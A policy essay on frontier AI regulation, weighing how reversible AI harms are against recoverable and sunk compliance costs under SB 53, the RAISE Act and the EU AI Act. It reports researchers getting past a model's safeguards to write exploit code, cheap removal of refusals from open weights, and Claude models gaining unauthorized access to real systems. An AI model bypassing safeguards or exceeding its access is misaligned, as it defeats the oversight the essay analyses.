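### Access through a company's servers

Most people use frontier models over the internet, while the weights stay on computers that the developer controls. The developer can therefore end everyone's access at once, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

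On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On June 12 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both, an order described in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned on July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary had confirmed the change.

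The suspension was reversible too. Even if it was a mistake, as Anthropic argued, customers got the models back after 19 days. A government that can suspend and restore a model has less need to settle every question before release.

A regulator needs the legal power to recall a model. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, notes that the administration has not published its framework for powerful models, so it is unclear even which models the framework covers. On August 2, 2026, European Union officials were due to gain the power to order model recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

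Switching off a model does not take back what users have already obtained from it. Someone who used Fable to write attack code on June 10 still had the code on June 13. Other developers can also train their own models on a model's answers, and the capabilities they copy remain after the original is withdrawn. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, writes that federal investigations found Chinese developers copying models this way through fraudulent accounts and proxy networks.

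### Published and stolen weights

After a single download, anyone can adapt an open-weight model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The House Homeland Security Committee adds that users can remove the safeguards from one leading open model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

That model comes from Zhipu, a Chinese company under US trade restrictions. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview. The committee notes that Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. No government can recall Zhipu's model if it proves more harmful than expected.

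Removing such models from the businesses that use them is a different and more tractable problem. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, reported the committee's warning that removal would take several years and cost taxpayers billions, but the committee's foreword gives those figures for earlier foreign technology, such as Huawei's network equipment. Congress was warned about Huawei in 2012 and later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace the equipment. The committee fears that AI will follow the same pattern, but it estimates that replacing AI models "can take months of work", which is a real but recoverable loss.

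Permanent copies of a model need not do permanent harm. As software owners fix the flaws that an old model can find, the model becomes less useful to attackers. In the terms of the pollution models, the stock of copies hardly decays, but the yearly harm from each copy may fall. How fast it falls depends on the kind of harm. A company can often install a software update within days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. A model that helps people make pathogens would therefore probably stay dangerous for longer than one that helps them break into computers.

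Theft has the same result as publication. A rule can make theft less likely by requiring better security. The EU offers the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to developers of general-purpose AI as a way to comply with its AI Act. The code describes the private attackers it covers as roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A foreign intelligence service could spend far more, so security that stops these attackers might not stop a government.

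Rules on publication face other obstacles. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether US law treats weights as protected speech. The federal government has also chosen to leave American open models out of its testing program. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the guidelines, that only makers of the most cyber-capable closed models would submit them for voluntary testing before release. The government may have good reasons, such as helping American open models compete with Chinese ones. But the exemption leaves out the models for which testing before release is most valuable, because nobody can withdraw them afterward.

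### Mass-casualty attacks and loss of control

The second question has a simple answer for an attack that kills many people, because nobody can repair a death. The first is harder because the answer depends on how far the attack has progressed. A company may notice a suspicious user before an attack and block the account. Blocking it no longer helps once the attacker has the necessary instructions and materials, and an engineered disease could keep spreading after the attacker's arrest.

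Cyberattacks vary more in how reversible their harms are. A bank can restore its systems from backups, and its customers may get their money back, but nobody can make stolen records secret again. An attack that causes a long power failure could also kill people. A regulator should therefore classify each consequence of a cyberattack separately.

Whether a rule on developers would prevent an attack depends on which model the attacker would use. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, an attacker breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026 using a Chinese open-source tool and a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Stricter safeguards at American companies would not have stopped an attacker who already had that tool and model.

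Loss of control differs from other AI harms because the harm is itself the inability to stop the model. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. If people lost this ability completely, they could not correct the mistake later, and the damage could be of any size.

AI failures less serious than a complete loss of control have already happened. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The company began a detailed analysis, planned an outside review and changed some of its practices. People could learn from these failures and respond, which they could not do if they had lost control completely. The incidents show that models sometimes act outside the limits their developers intended, but not how likely a model is to escape all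 correction.

Rules on developers address this danger better than they address misuse by outsiders, because a highly capable system would probably first run inside the company that built it. California already requires large developers to assess the risks of using their own models internally. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organization, argues that voluntary reports have proved insufficient and wants mandatory incident reporting backed by power to investigate. Such a rule would give officials more information, but it would lower the risk only if someone acted on it.

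### Dependence on AI tools

Companies, schools and governments may come to rely on AI tools so heavily that giving them up is very difficult. In some economic models, certain users can never switch back. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) gives schools as a possible example, but it assumes they could not switch back and does not measure whether they could.

The evidence so far suggests that dependence on an AI model is expensive to reverse but not permanent. A business can replace a model if it knows where the model is in use, and most of the damage from dependence is the cost of replacing it. That cost can rise. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that, after a period of very low prices, new licenses for some Chinese models require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

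Testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities would barely reduce this dependence. Purchasing rules would do more, and the committee recommends several, including a record of the AI components in each product and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. Dependence is therefore a poor argument for an early safety rule on frontier developers.

But it can make other harms harder to stop. Customers could turn to other models while Fable was unavailable, but if hospitals or electricity networks could not operate without a particular model, a government might hesitate to suspend it even after learning it was dangerous. The answer to the first question would then change, even though the company could still switch the model off.

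### What the law counts as catastrophic

Lawmakers have written their own definitions of the harms that matter most. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its most demanding duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines catastrophic risk by the size of a single incident and how a model contributes to it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's law uses the same test (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*) and takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

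| Law or code | What qualifies | Role of irreversibility |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. | None |
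| EU AI Act and code of practice | A risk specific to the most advanced models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. | One of six contributing characteristics, but not essential |

Neither definition requires irreversibility. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* comes closest. It lists lasting changes that are permanent or would take extraordinary effort to remedy as one sign of a systemic risk, but a risk can qualify without this feature. The code also names four risks that developers must always consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It does not rank them by how permanent they are.

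Judging harms by their size singles out different cases than judging them by whether they can be undone. A model that causes $1.2 billion of damage to buildings can meet the American definition even if insurers pay and the owners rebuild within two years. An open-weight model that helps criminals commit 5,000 separate thefts of $1 million each may not meet it, because no single incident is large enough, even though nobody can withdraw the model.

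Reporting rules have the same gap. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury. But the theft is the irreversible step, and copies may have spread widely by the time someone is hurt. The EU's reporting deadlines are better suited to irreversible harm. The law firm BCLP summarizes them as two days for a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

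Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which governments should not postpone preventive measures if delay may have irreversible consequences. As stated, the principle considers only the harm, so it gives no guidance on how to weigh permanent harm against compliance costs that cannot be recovered, or on what to do if the preventive measure might not work.

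### Whether a rule would lower the risk

The most serious doubt about early regulation of frontier AI is whether it would reduce the risk of irreversible harm. Someone can accept that an engineered pandemic would do enormous, permanent harm and still reject a frontier rule because they think it would not change the chance of one.

The doubt has several parts, which a short formula can keep apart. Let s be the share of the hazard that comes from models the rule covers, e the fraction of that hazard its safeguards would block, and d the fraction of blocked users who would succeed with an uncovered model instead. The rule then reduces the hazard by the fraction

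s × e × (1 − d).

Suppose covered models account for 80% of a 1% annual risk of catastrophe, and safeguards block 90% of that share. If nobody can switch to another model, the rule removes 72% of the risk. With a discount rate of 4%, that is worth about 3.4 years of everything the catastrophe would destroy. If three-quarters of the blocked users succeed elsewhere, the rule removes only 18% of the risk, which is worth about 0.75 years. Safeguards that work well can therefore achieve little when close substitutes are available.

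Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers only five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. California's legislators acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and require more legislation.

The June suspension also illustrates substitution. The government acted after Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight models tested on the exploit reproduced it, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) concludes that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available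 elsewhere. However, Anthropic had an interest in ending the suspension, and its tests cover only the tasks in Amazon's report. Fable's underlying model could do much more than these tasks required, and there may have been no substitute for its most advanced abilities.

Even then, the protection may be brief. If an open-weight model matches a restricted one after five months, the restricted model's safeguards can prevent misuse of that level of capability only for those five months. Halving a hazard of 1% for five months is worth about 0.04 years of what the catastrophe would destroy, while halving it permanently is worth 2.2 years.

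Supporters of early rules reply that the most dangerous new abilities usually appear first at the companies the rules cover, and that each new model opens a new gap before others catch up. A rule that applies to every frontier model therefore stays effective for the newest capabilities, even though it becomes less effective for older ones. Supporters add that defenders can use the gap. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected security partners so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had an equivalent model. Five months of repairs may lower the risk long after the gap closes.

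Better security at a few American companies would also slow developers that no American rule covers, if Chinese developers progress partly by copying the outputs of American models or if someone steals weights. How much it would slow them depends on how much of their progress comes from copying, which outsiders cannot easily measure.

A government can also extend a rule later. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions that determine who is covered. California could realistically extend the law to another developer in the state, but covering a developer in China that publishes its weights would require an international agreement or controls on who may use those weights.

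### What safeguards achieve

The best recent evidence concerns misuse of models that companies serve over the internet. Before releasing Fable, Anthropic worked with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards. None found a universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and there was still none known at the end of June.

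Amazon's researchers nevertheless found a narrower technique within days of the release. Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says it stops the technique in over 99% of cases. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that the center's researchers agreed they were extraordinarily strong. CyberScoop also reported that the center had stress-tested the new safeguards.

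These results are good evidence that safeguards can make misuse harder. But the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and CyberScoop expects it to make Fable harder to use for defensive security. These drawbacks fall on users and do not appear in a developer's compliance budget.

A high blocking rate does not reduce danger by the same percentage, because people can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through and attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a company that watches for repeated failures can close the account well before the hundredth. For this reason, Anthropic monitors use as well as training the model to refuse. It still thinks someone will likely find a universal bypass eventually, and that making any model completely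 resistant is probably impossible.

The evidence is much less encouraging for open weights. The user controls the computer the model runs on, so the developer cannot watch for misuse, update a classifier or close an account, and removing built-in refusals is inexpensive. A rule that only requires safeguards inside the model will therefore do little to lower the risk once the weights are public. An effective rule has to affect whether the developer releases the weights, or what dangerous knowledge the model acquires during training.

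Evidence about how well safeguards work also doesn't show how much a rule adds. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide most of what it contains. According to the bill, the major developers already had such frameworks, though their reporting was uneven. A regulator should credit the rule only with safeguards that developers would not have adopted, or would have dropped, without it, just as the rule's cost excludes what they would have spent anyway. Counting the benefits of voluntary safeguards but not their costs would make almost any rule look worthwhile.

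Blocking rates and testing hours do not measure how many attacks safeguards have prevented, let alone how many a law has prevented. California's emergency services office must begin publishing annual summaries of reported incidents in January 2027, and New York's equivalent follows a year later. Even these summaries will count only incidents that happened at developers the laws cover.

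## Estimating how much of the cost of AI rules is sunk

A law that copies safeguards developers already use may add little safety, but it also adds little cost. To estimate K, the cost that a frontier rule causes, and φ, its recoverable share, a regulator can take each duty in the rule through four steps:

1. Describe what the developer has to do.
2. Estimate the cost, keeping the one-time cost of setting up apart from the yearly cost of carrying on.
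3. Subtract what the developer would have spent without the rule.
4. Estimate how much of the remaining cost would stop, or come back, if the government repealed the rule.

Suppose a duty costs S to set up and a each year afterward. If the duty lasts indefinitely and the company can recover none of S, then at a discount rate of r

K = S + a/r and φ = (a/r) / (S + a/r).

At a 4% discount rate, the cost of a duty that takes $1 million to set up and $200,000 a year to maintain has a present value of $6 million. Repeal saves $5 million of future payments, so φ is 83%.

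AI laws may not last indefinitely. If lawmakers replaced this duty after five years, the set-up cost would be about half the total instead of a sixth. Low set-up costs therefore matter more for a rule that will soon be out of date.

### What a developer saves or keeps after repeal

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) distinguishes administrative costs, such as paperwork, from substantive costs, such as redesigning a product to meet a standard. Most of the administrative cost of a frontier AI rule is wages, which stop when the work stops. Substantive costs are harder to classify as sunk or not.

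| Duty | What the developer pays for | What happens after repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Specialist staff, testing tools, computing time | Mostly recoverable. Staff can move to other work, and the tools help with product development. |
| Documentation | Staff time, record-keeping systems | Past work is sunk, but future work stops. |
| Incident procedures | Monitoring, reporting channels, staff on call | The small set-up cost is sunk. The procedures remain useful for ordinary failures and breaches. |
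| Audits | Auditors' fees, managers' and lawyers' time | Future fees stop. Leaked information stays leaked. |
| Weight security | Special hardware, restricted facilities, slower research | Much of the building cost is sunk, but the system still protects trade secrets. |
| Legal work | Interpreting the law, registering, reviewing publications | The first interpretation is sunk, but continuing advice stops. |
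| Delayed releases | Benefits that users go without | Past losses are permanent, but future delays end. |

Weight security is probably the largest cost that is mostly sunk, and it is also useful for purposes other than compliance. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on a system to protect its weights, and the system is worth $7 million to the company because it keeps competitors from stealing trade secrets. The company would not have bought the system voluntarily, but the rule's net cost to it is only $3 million, all of which is sunk if nobody else can use the system. A regulator who subtracts the $7 million from K should not count it again as money recovered if the rule is repealed.

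If the developer would have bought the same system two years later anyway, the rule costs even less. At a discount rate of 4%, paying $10 million two years early costs about $0.8 million. This may apply to much of the security that a frontier rule requires, since companies have growing commercial reasons to protect their model weights.

Audits look like the opposite case, because a company can stop hiring auditors whenever the law allows. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes such reviews expensive. Reviewers charge more when the work takes longer, as it does when information is scattered across departments. Senior managers have to negotiate the terms, and lawyers may have to supervise access to documents. Some of these costs are the same however narrow the review is, so they are a greater burden for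 small companies.

The cheapest audit Homewood and colleagues describe is an occasional review in which a large accounting firm reads public documents and organization charts. In the most thorough, accountants and technical experts examine code and monitoring systems every year, and a bad result can delay a release. Their costs would differ greatly, so a cost estimate for "an audit" is of little use until the law specifies which kind.

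Audits can also cause permanent losses. Reviewers may learn about security weaknesses or unpublished research methods, and a developer cannot undo a leak of that knowledge. Homewood and colleagues cite a study by Benaroch (2021) that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They expect that vetting reviewers carefully, limiting their access and recording which files they open will reduce the risk, and they note that a review may also find weaknesses before an attacker does.

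### Published cost estimates

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the AI policy nonprofit The Future Society, estimates the cost of testing and documenting a general-purpose model. The estimate is based on a draft article proposed by the European Parliament, which The Future Society considered the strictest version then under negotiation. It combines public data with expert interviews and costs from other regulated industries, such as carmaking and medical devices.

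| Computing operations used in training | Internal evaluations | External evaluations | Documentation and quality management | Total per model | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €0.36 million | €0.10 million | €0.36 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €0.48 million | €0.14 million | €0.36 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €0.64 million | €0.41 million | €0.36 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

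For the smallest of these models, internal evaluation requires five additional full-time staff for three months at San Francisco salaries. The time rises by a third for each tenfold increase in computing. Investment in a model grows much faster, so compliance costs are a smaller share of the investment for larger models.

The euro amounts are more useful than the percentages, which depend on what compliance costs are compared with. The Future Society compares them with the full price of the chips and other equipment needed to build a model, €457 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, even though a company can use the same chips for later models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead uses the research organization Epoch AI's estimate of $41 million for the training run alone. That raises GPT-4's compliance costs from 0.22% to between 2% and 3%.

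The estimate has other limits. The Future Society, which produced it, was arguing for stricter rules, and the draft article it priced never became law in that form. The estimate has no separate amount for the adequate cybersecurity the draft required, and it leaves out incident reporting and delayed releases. Its figure for internal evaluations covers salaries but not computing time. No sound estimate seems to exist for the cost of the final EU duties on general-purpose models.

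*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats much higher estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. If both figures describe the same project, its development cost is only about €2.4 million. At 17%, compliance for a $1 billion training run would cost $170 million, which is not plausible for duties that consist mainly of staff time. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, still called the EU's final code of practice a "disproportionate burden" on AI providers, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025).

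For SB 53, the official figures cover only what the state would spend. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) puts the Department of Justice's costs at $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year afterward, for eight staff and outside consultants. Planning a public computing cluster, which the bill also required, would cost about $2.5 million. Legislators later changed the bill substantially and moved incident reports to another department. There appears to be no sound estimate of what the final law costs developers.

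The best-known estimates of compliance time for the RAISE Act come from one of its critics. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) used several leading language models to estimate, from the bill's text, the hours a frontier company would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At the time, the bill required regular outside audits, five years of testing records and a judgment that each release was not unreasonably risky. New York later replaced that text with a version much closer to California's law, so the final law probably requires less work.

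Language models have no data on what companies spend on these tasks, and their estimates differed by a factor of more than two. Official estimates may be no better. An earlier article, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), looked at a proposed federal rule that would have required developers to report on advanced models every quarter. The Commerce Department expected a total of 5,000 hours a year for at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Three trade groups said this was far too low. Language model estimates for the first year were 280, 380 and 1,140 hours.

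Rinehart also cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditing agency, of 200 official paperwork estimates. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often relied on the judgment of individual analysts, and few checked their estimates afterward.

Even so, the paperwork would have to cost far more than anyone has estimated to matter much to a frontier developer. Suppose the highest estimate for the RAISE Act, 2,810 hours, is right, and the company pays contractors $395 an hour, Rinehart's quoted market rate for software engineers. The first year would then cost $1.1 million, or about 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million threshold. Anthropic's chief executive predicted that training a frontier model in 2024 would cost about $1 billion, and the next generation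 closer to $10 billion. According to an Epoch AI study cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), computing accounts for most of what AI companies spend.

Most of this paperwork cost is also recoverable. If the first year takes 1,070 hours and later years take 280 each, set-up is 790 hours, and the recoverable share φ is about 90% at a discount rate of 4%. Using the highest estimates for both the first year and later years gives 97%. The least favorable combination, 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 in each later year, gives 73%, close to the break-even share of about 75% in Pindyck's example. These shares assume that the law would otherwise last indefinitely. If it would last only five years, set-up would be between 13% and 64% of the total.

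None of these estimates covers weight security or the effects of delay. A regulator would have to collect figures for both from developers, who have a reason to overstate them.

### What existing safety frameworks save

Homewood and colleagues report that 12 companies had published a safety framework by May 2025. Existing documents can also count toward a law's requirements. Under the RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, a developer can meet the transparency report requirement by including the information in a system card, which many developers already release with new models.

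Suppose a developer voluntarily spends $20 million a year on testing and safeguards, and a law requires the same work plus reports that cost another $500,000 a year. The law adds $500,000 a year to the developer's costs, not $20.5 million, which reduces the sunk cost of regulating early.

There are several situations in which an existing framework saves less than this calculation suggests:

- **The law requires more than the framework contains.** California lets developers decide most of the content. By contrast, the frameworks that companies submit under the EU code must meet specified criteria for managing risk, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains. A company whose framework falls short has to do new work.
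- **The company would have weakened its framework.** A developer can drop a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive. Under the RAISE Act, it can still change its framework, but it must publish its reasons within 30 days, and the state can fine it for breaking the version in force. The law then costs whatever the company would have saved by dropping the promise.
- **The company adopted its framework because it expected a law.** Some of the spending that looks voluntary is then an early cost of regulation, and subtracting all of it makes the law look too cheap.
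- **A new developer crosses the threshold.** It may have no framework to build on, so it pays the full cost of setting one up.

A similar calculation applies when several governments pass similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the Illinois law will take effect in 2027. New York opened its registration portal in November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and developers must register by January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster notes that California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, so complying with one law completes most of the work of complying with the other.

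The remaining differences are mainly in reporting. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists a 15-day deadline for reporting safety incidents in California and a 72-hour deadline in New York. New York also charges large developers the cost of running its oversight office. If that office cost $2 million a year, the same as California's estimate for its Department of Justice, and eight companies shared the bill equally, each would pay $250,000 a year.

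The overlap also reduces what developers would save from repeal. If California repealed SB 53, they would still need the same framework for New York. They would save only the cost of what California alone requires, such as separate reports to its emergency services office. An analyst who gives California's law a low cost because of the overlap should therefore not assume that repealing it would save much.

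### Benefits lost through delay

Compliance budgets leave out what society loses if a rule delays useful AI. If a new model is worth $1.2 billion a year more to its users than the model it replaces, each day of delay costs about $3.3 million. Half a day of delay would cost more than The Future Society's entire compliance cost estimate for the largest model, and a month would cost $100 million.

Critics of AI regulation consider lost output and innovation its main cost. A paper on state and local AI laws from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, counts output lost in the short run and products never developed in the long run. It compares AI to electricity, which improved production in nearly every industry, and argues that slowing AI's spread would therefore do damage far beyond the companies that sell it. It cites forecasts by Goldman Sachs and other financial institutions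 that AI could raise world output by 2% to 10% within a few years.

O'Keefe and Frazier cite a study by Janßen and colleagues, which found that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation drove about a third of apps off the Google Play store. The study also found that users' benefit from the app market fell by about a third. O'Keefe and Frazier add that such losses can grow much larger than compliance costs over time, because economic growth compounds.

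A small effect on growth can outweigh every cost discussed so far. Suppose a rule reduces annual growth by 0.01 percentage points for ten years in an economy of $30 trillion. By the end of that period, output will be about $30 billion a year lower. If growth returns to its old rate after repeal but the economy never catches up, the loss continues every year. But nobody could detect an effect that small in economic statistics, so the argument depends on judgments about how rules affect innovation.

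How much of this loss is sunk depends on how much of it continues after repeal. Repeal can't give patients back the months they spent without a better medical tool, but it prevents further delays. In Pindyck's two-date model, this kind of loss recurs each year while the rule is in force. It can make an early rule fail the ordinary cost-benefit test, but it adds little to the option value of waiting. Losses that continue after repeal, such as a company that never gets started or a research group that moves abroad and stays there, do add to that option value.

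Defenders of frontier rules reply that SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not make developers wait for official approval, and that a developer can publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model. A release will be late only if the company's own framework requires more work first, and even then the law causes only part of the delay. Licensing, by contrast, would make every release wait for a decision.

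The evidence from privacy law may also be a poor guide. The EU's privacy rules apply to companies of every size, including the makers of small apps, while the most demanding frontier duties apply to a handful of very large ones. The Cato paper says that laws covering more uses have larger opportunity costs. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that rules on how people use AI can be as burdensome as rules on models, and often more so. An objection to AI laws in general is therefore weaker when applied to a law that covers only frontier developers.

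Users may also have good substitutes. If a delay sends customers to a competitor's model, the developer loses revenue, but most of that money goes to the competitor. Society loses only the difference in value between the two models. Close substitutes also reduce the benefit of a delay, because people who want to misuse the delayed model can switch to another model too.

Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, accept that standard cost-benefit analysis cannot easily handle AI rules, because uncertainty is large and the harm could be near-existential. They conclude that policymakers should err on the side of caution but keep the ability to change course. Caution favors a rule only if the rule would make such harm less likely.

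Some proposals would deliberately impose a delay. O'Keefe and Frazier discuss a six-month "adaptation buffer", during which a developer could not distribute the weights of its most advanced models. AI may make paperwork cheaper, but it cannot shorten a fixed waiting period. The loss would still be smaller than under a six-month ban on the model, because people could use it through the developer's servers in the meantime. They would lose only what open weights add, such as the ability to modify the model or run it privately.

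### Drafting a rule that costs less to abandon

Gibson and Tang suggest treating AI regulation as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. Lawmakers create or remove these options when they draft the rule, so two laws with the same duties can differ greatly in the share of their cost that is recoverable.

**Phased start dates** let a government cancel an expensive duty before anyone has paid for it. An early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). If they had kept it, California would still have had more than four years to learn whether audits were worthwhile. The EU also phased in its powers over general-purpose models, with enforcement due to start in 2026 for new models and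 in 2027 for existing ones, according to PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Final AI Code of Practice to Guide Compliance*.

Delaying a rule's start date lets a government change its mind before compliance costs are sunk, but only until companies begin to prepare. If a rule takes effect in two years and requires a secure facility that takes 18 months to build, companies must commit money within about six months, so the government would need to reconsider the rule before then.

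Sunset clauses end a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. This makes an unnecessary rule more likely to end, because its supporters have to win a vote to keep it. But a useful rule can also lapse, and companies may put off long-lived investments, such as weight security, if they expect the rule to expire.

Revisable thresholds let a government release companies from a rule or extend it to others. Before passing SB 53, California's legislators raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and only they can change it again. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that New York gives its regulator the power to make rules. In the EU, the Commission can update the computing threshold above which it presumes that a model poses systemic risk, according to its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

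Thresholds based on computing need such revisions. In 2023, training a model with 10²⁶ operations cost about $100 million, according to O'Keefe and Frazier, but that cost falls as chips improve. The EU threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. According to interface, a European policy research organization, the drafters of the EU code expected its safety chapter to cover 5 to 15 companies at a time, while the threshold would have covered about 33 models. Several of those models may come from the same company, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. A fixed threshold will gradually cover developers that are far from the frontier and less able to pay.

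Raising a threshold spares newly exempt companies future compliance costs, but they do not recover what they already spent on setup. Frequent changes can increase sunk costs, because companies just below the threshold may prepare for a duty that never applies to them.

**Duties that begin at a stated capability** reduce sunk costs most when an expensive safeguard is needed only if a model proves dangerous. Suppose testing costs $2 million a year, strong weight security costs $100 million, and there is a 30% chance that any model will become dangerous enough to need that security. A law that requires both today sinks the $100 million for certain. A law that requires testing today, and security only after a test finds the dangerous capability, has an expected security cost of $30 million.

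This design works only if the tests are reliable and the safeguard can be ready in time. If security takes a year to build, the trigger has to be a weaker capability that normally appears at least a year before the dangerous one. Otherwise the developer has to stop work or leave a dangerous model poorly protected. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already contain a form of this design. They require large developers to describe their capability thresholds and the safeguards they apply after each assessment, but the developers choose both.

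O'Keefe and Frazier propose a different trigger, based on the cost of compliance. A law would take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. In their example, a law restricts the export of models that would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The law takes effect one month after the Commerce Secretary finds that an automated test can identify such models. The test must cost at most $10,000 per model, wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models, and miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones.

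Such a trigger limits what every company has to pay, including small ones, and gives AI companies a reason to develop the test. But as O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge, a model might be able to help make a pathogen before any cheap, accurate test exists, and the law would not yet apply. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by starting the duty as soon as either the cheap test or clear evidence of the dangerous capability appears.

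Creating a new agency is harder to reverse than any of these measures. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) examined a proposed ballot measure to create a commission to oversee certain frontier AI companies. It estimated that the commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly covered by fees and penalties. It also said companies might change their research or investment in California in response, but that this was uncertain. The yearly spending would stop if voters abolished the commission, but investment that had moved elsewhere might not return.

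### The EU's postponement

In July 2026 the EU postponed one of the most expensive parts of its AI Act, the duties for high-risk systems. These are systems used in sensitive fields such as hiring, education and migration, or built into regulated products. The EU made the change through Regulation 2026/1744, which it published on July 24 and which took effect on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

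The duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, less than a week later. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is December 2, 2027 for standalone systems, such as hiring software, and August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the duties were delayed partly because companies did not yet have the technical standards and guidance they needed to comply.

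The postponement is evidence that AI rules are hard to time, but it gave frontier developers no extension because it did not cover the duties on general-purpose models. The same regulation also added new prohibited uses of AI and gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

No reliable figure appears to exist for what companies had spent on the high-risk duties by July 2026. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, as reported by The Future Society, estimated the cost of a quality management system at about €330,000 and technical documentation at €20,000 to €30,000 for one high-risk system. By those estimates, a company that had finished both would have spent about €350,000.

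The company has spent most of that money early rather than wasted it, because the duties still apply from 2027 or 2028. At a discount rate of 4%, spending €350,000 sixteen months too soon costs about €18,000. The loss may be larger if the eventual standards force the company to rebuild part of its system. If the EU had repealed the duties, the company would have lost everything it could not use for another purpose.

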